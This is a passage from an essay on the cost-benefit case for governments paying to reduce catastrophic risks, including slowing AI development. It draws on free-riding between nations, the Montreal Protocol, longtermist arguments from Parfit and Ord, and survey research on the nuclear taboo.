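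Thornley replied that the calculation was deliberately cautious at every step and left out the benefit of preventing smaller disasters, and that more realistic inputs would probably justify each part of the package. He added that a speculative estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, provided it's unbiased. But the risk estimates may be biased upward. People who spend their careers on catastrophic risk were probably more worried than average to begin with, and the superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave much lower figures for nuclear war. If the true risk of disaster were 0.2% a decade instead of 1.85%, and the package removed the same fraction of it, the benefit would be about $70 billion and the package would fail the cost-benefit test.

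The same method can be used to judge whether slowing AI development is worth the cost. Suppose a delay cost the United States 1% of one year's GDP. At $10 million a life, the delay would be worth it if it cut the risk of everyone dying by more than about 0.009 percentage points, or one in 11,000. The cut would have to be that large even after allowing for rivals who don't slow down.

### Why national self-interest pays too little

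Suppose a programme costs $100 billion and cuts the risk of everyone dying by 0.01 percentage points. Suppose also that each country values only its own citizens' lives, at $10 million per life.

| | Population (millions) | Lives saved on average | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 340 | 34,000 | $340 billion |
| Japan | 123 | 12,300 | $123 billion |
| Germany | 84 | 8,400 | $84 billion |
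| Britain | 69 | 6,900 | $69 billion |
| New Zealand | 5.3 | 530 | $5 billion |
| The world | 8,200 | 820,000 | $8,200 billion |

On self-interest alone, the United States should pay for the programme even if no other country helps. New Zealand should not, although a catastrophe would kill its people too. The programme is worth its cost only to rich countries with more than 100 million people. If India valued a life at $300,000, roughly in proportion to its income, the programme would be worth only about $44 billion to its 1.45 billion people.

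A country large enough to gain from funding the programme alone still may not pay for it. Japan gains $23 billion if it funds the programme itself, but $123 billion if the United States funds it instead. The United States would also rather Japan paid, so the two are playing Chicken. Usually the country with the most at stake pays and the others free ride.

The large country will also stop spending too early. Suppose each $100 billion instalment buys half as much safety as the one before. The second is worth $170 billion to the United States and the third $85 billion, so a self-interested United States would stop at $200 billion. If every life on Earth is valued at $10 million, the world should pay for seven instalments, and the last five would together save almost 400,000 more lives in expectation. Even if the average life is valued at only $1.5 million, to allow for poorer countries, the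 world should pay for four.

An agreement between self-interested countries can close part of this gap. The third instalment is worth $31 billion to Japan. If Japan offers $25 billion and the United States pays the other $75 billion, both gain. Japan can't free ride, since the United States wouldn't pay the full $100 billion alone. Shulman and Thornley make the same point about a $1 trillion measure that cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. It would cost too much for the United States alone on their cautious assumptions, but would be worthwhile for a coalition.

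They also note that citizens free ride on people who campaign for a safer world, and that politicians gain little from supporting the cause as long as voters don't know about the risks.

### The treaty that paid for itself

In at least one case, a country's own interest was enough reason to cooperate. In 1974 two chemists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer, which blocks the sunlight that causes skin cancer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited CFCs, nearly every country joined, and world emissions of ozone-destroying chemicals fell by more than 95%. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that the United States supported the treaty because it was a bargain for Americans. The Reagan administration was divided until a study by the president's economic advisers found that the value of preventing deaths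 from skin cancer far exceeded the cost.

The United States would have gained from cutting its emissions even if no other country had done so. The Environmental Protection Agency put the cost to Americans at about $21 billion in 1985 prices. The benefit was about $1.4 trillion if only the United States acted and $3.6 trillion if the other countries did too. The United States therefore didn't face a Prisoner's Dilemma, because its best choice was to cut emissions whatever others did. Many other countries also cut emissions earlier and further than the treaty required.

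Britain was slower to support controls on CFCs, because exporting them earned it foreign currency and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the largest producers. American companies had also lobbied against controls, but by 1986 they were making progress on substitutes, and DuPont, the biggest producer, came to support international limits. It probably expected to sell the replacements.

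Sunstein contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which prominent studies expected to cost the United States much more than it would gain. The Senate opposed it 95–0. Daniel Magraw, responding to a later version of the article (Sunstein 2008) in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, thought that it played down how different the two problems are and trusted cost-benefit analysis too much. Sunstein leaves some room for motives besides self-interest. The American ozone study used a fairly low discount rate, which suggests concern for later generations, though only of Americans.

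Thornley cites the Montreal Protocol as a reason for optimism about sharing the cost of preventing catastrophes. It's a good precedent for funding safety research or pandemic monitoring, where one country's effort helps whatever the others do, but a weaker one for slowing an AI race. European companies that kept making CFCs gained some market share, but no government thought it would dominate the world by being the last to give them up.

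### Counting people in other countries

About 24 of every 25 lives that the $100 billion programme saves are outside the United States. Even slight concern for them changes the calculation, especially for small countries. If a government values each foreigner's life at 1% of a citizen's, or $100,000, the programme's value to the United States rises from $340 billion to about $419 billion, which doesn't change its decision. For New Zealand the value rises from $5 billion to $87 billion, and at a weight of 1.2% New Zealand should pay for the whole programme by itself.

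That won't happen, since New Zealand would have to raise $100 billion, and even a generous country can leave the job to others. But it does show how little altruism the small countries would need to pay a fair share. There is a precedent for counting harm to foreigners. The Biden administration included it when estimating the damage from carbon dioxide, which made several American climate rules easier to justify.

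### Counting people who don't exist yet

At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. He believed the difference between the 99% war and the war that kills everyone was very much greater, because survivors could rebuild and civilisation might have most of its history still to come.

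Someone who counts only people alive now, as Bostrom does in his argument about superintelligence, has to side with the majority, because the first war kills about 8.1 billion people and the second kills only about 82 million more. But if humanity could otherwise last another million years, with eight billion people alive at a time and each living for 80 years, there would be 100 trillion future lives. If those lives count too, killing the last 1% of the population would be far worse than killing the other 99%.

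Whether people see human extinction as uniquely bad depends on how the question is asked. In a survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), 23% judged it uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share was 50% among people prompted to think about long-term consequences, and 77% among those told to suppose that life in the future would be much better than today.

Longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, have used numbers like these to argue for much more spending on prevention. Shulman and Thornley share the concern but think the best-known version of the argument is too demanding to guide a democracy. In the example, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.01 points saves ten billion future lives on average. At $10 million each, that would justify spending about 800 years of the world's output. Voters would remove a government that took this seriously, because it would pay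 researchers to stop working on slightly risky technologies, build sealed colonies underground, and cut pensions and medical care to fund these measures.

They therefore want governments to spend what cost-benefit analysis supports, plus whatever citizens will freely pay for the sake of later generations. If each American gave $5 a year, the total would be $1.65 billion a year, which they think could build extensive refuges for survivors of a disaster. They also expect this approach to remove nearly as much extinction risk as a policy based on concern for the far future, because the best measures pass a cost-benefit test and each measure leaves less risk for the next to remove. For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the first chance remove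 half a percentage point of risk on their own, but only a quarter of a point if better detection has already halved the second chance.

Concern for the far future also changes which danger takes priority. Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%. He puts the chance that nuclear war permanently ruins humanity's prospects at only 0.1%, compared with 10% for AI. Selfish citizens therefore have more reason to worry about nuclear war, relative to AI, than people who care mainly about the next million years.

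Ord replied that longtermism doesn't have to demand too much. Someone can believe that people matter equally whenever they live and still think there are limits to what a government may demand, just as people who value foreigners equally don't conclude that they must give away everything they own. Other reasons for dreading extinction, such as a sense of duty to the thousands of generations who handed the world on, don't depend on enormous numbers of future people. He also defended leaders who go further than their voters on moral grounds, as some did in ending slavery.

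In practice, Ord's proposals are modest. In *The Precipice* (2020), he suggested raising the world's spending on existential risk at least a hundredfold, from under 0.001% of its output, with perhaps 1% as a longer-term target. The recommended spending in Jones's average simulation is about 8% of output for AI risk alone, even though nobody in the simulation cares about future generations.

Thornley reasonably replied that these gentler moral arguments don't tell an official how much risk reduction a billion dollars has to buy. But Ord is probably right that cost-benefit tables bore or repel most voters, and that moral arguments are better at getting policies onto the agenda. Thornley accepted that campaigners could use such arguments, as long as the policies they ask for would also pass the cost-benefit test.

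### Does morality restrain anyone?

The best evidence comes from nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that fear of retaliation can't fully explain why no country has used them since 1945. The United States fought Vietnam and Iraq without using nuclear weapons, though neither country had any. She attributes this restraint to a growing belief that using them is wrong. Even leaders who didn't share this belief felt constrained by it. At a National Security Council meeting in 1953, Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the taboo.

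Self-interest can explain some of these cases, though, because leaders don't need a moral reason to avoid using a weapon that wouldn't help them. In a 1966 study for the Pentagon, four scientists concluded that tactical nuclear weapons would give the United States no decisive advantage in Vietnam, and that American forces would suffer badly if the other side acquired some and used them in return. In 1991, Iraq was already losing without the United States using nuclear weapons.

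Experiments can separate the two motives by making nuclear weapons useful. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) gave Americans a mock news story about an al-Qaeda nuclear laboratory in Syria. In the story, the military could destroy the laboratory with conventional or nuclear weapons, and either would kill about 1,000 civilians. The experiment varied only how likely the conventional strike was to work.

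| Chance that the nuclear strike works | Chance that the conventional strike works | Preferred the nuclear strike |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | about 19% |
| 90% | 70% | about 39% |
| 90% | 45% | about 51% |

When the weapons were equally effective, about four in five people avoided the nuclear one. But many dropped their objection when the nuclear weapon was more effective. Those who still opposed using it mostly worried about setting a precedent that others might follow against America or its allies, which is largely a selfish reason.

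In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) presented respondents with a hypothetical war that began when Iran attacked an American aircraft carrier and has since stalled. The president can march on Tehran and lose 20,000 American soldiers, or force a surrender by dropping a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad, killing 100,000 civilians. About 56% preferred the bomb, and about 48% still did when the death toll was two million. Respondents who chose the bomb at the higher toll were accepting 100 Iranian civilian deaths for each American soldier saved, which is the same 1% weight that was nearly enough to make New Zealand pay for the whole programme. Some also wanted to punish Iran or thought the bomb would end the war sooner, so the ratio isn't a clean measure of how they value foreign lives.

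When the choice was conventional bombing that would also kill 100,000 people, support rose to about 67%. The 11-point difference is roughly the effect of the nuclear weapon itself. It suggests that some people feel a special horror of nuclear weapons, but too few to prevent a majority from supporting the nuclear strike.

These results weaken the case that public opinion restrains leaders, but they don't refute Tannenwald. The respondents spent a few minutes on a story, while a president would have to live with having ordered a nuclear strike. Her evidence is about the officials who make the decision, and they spend years among colleagues and allies who treat nuclear use as unthinkable. If she is right, the taboo gives leaders another personal reason not to launch a first strike, even if they are selfish and only want to avoid disgrace.

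The nuclear taboo was weak in 1945 and grew over decades, helped by protest movements and countries without the bomb. A similar taboo on reckless AGI development would be harder to build without an equally clear line.
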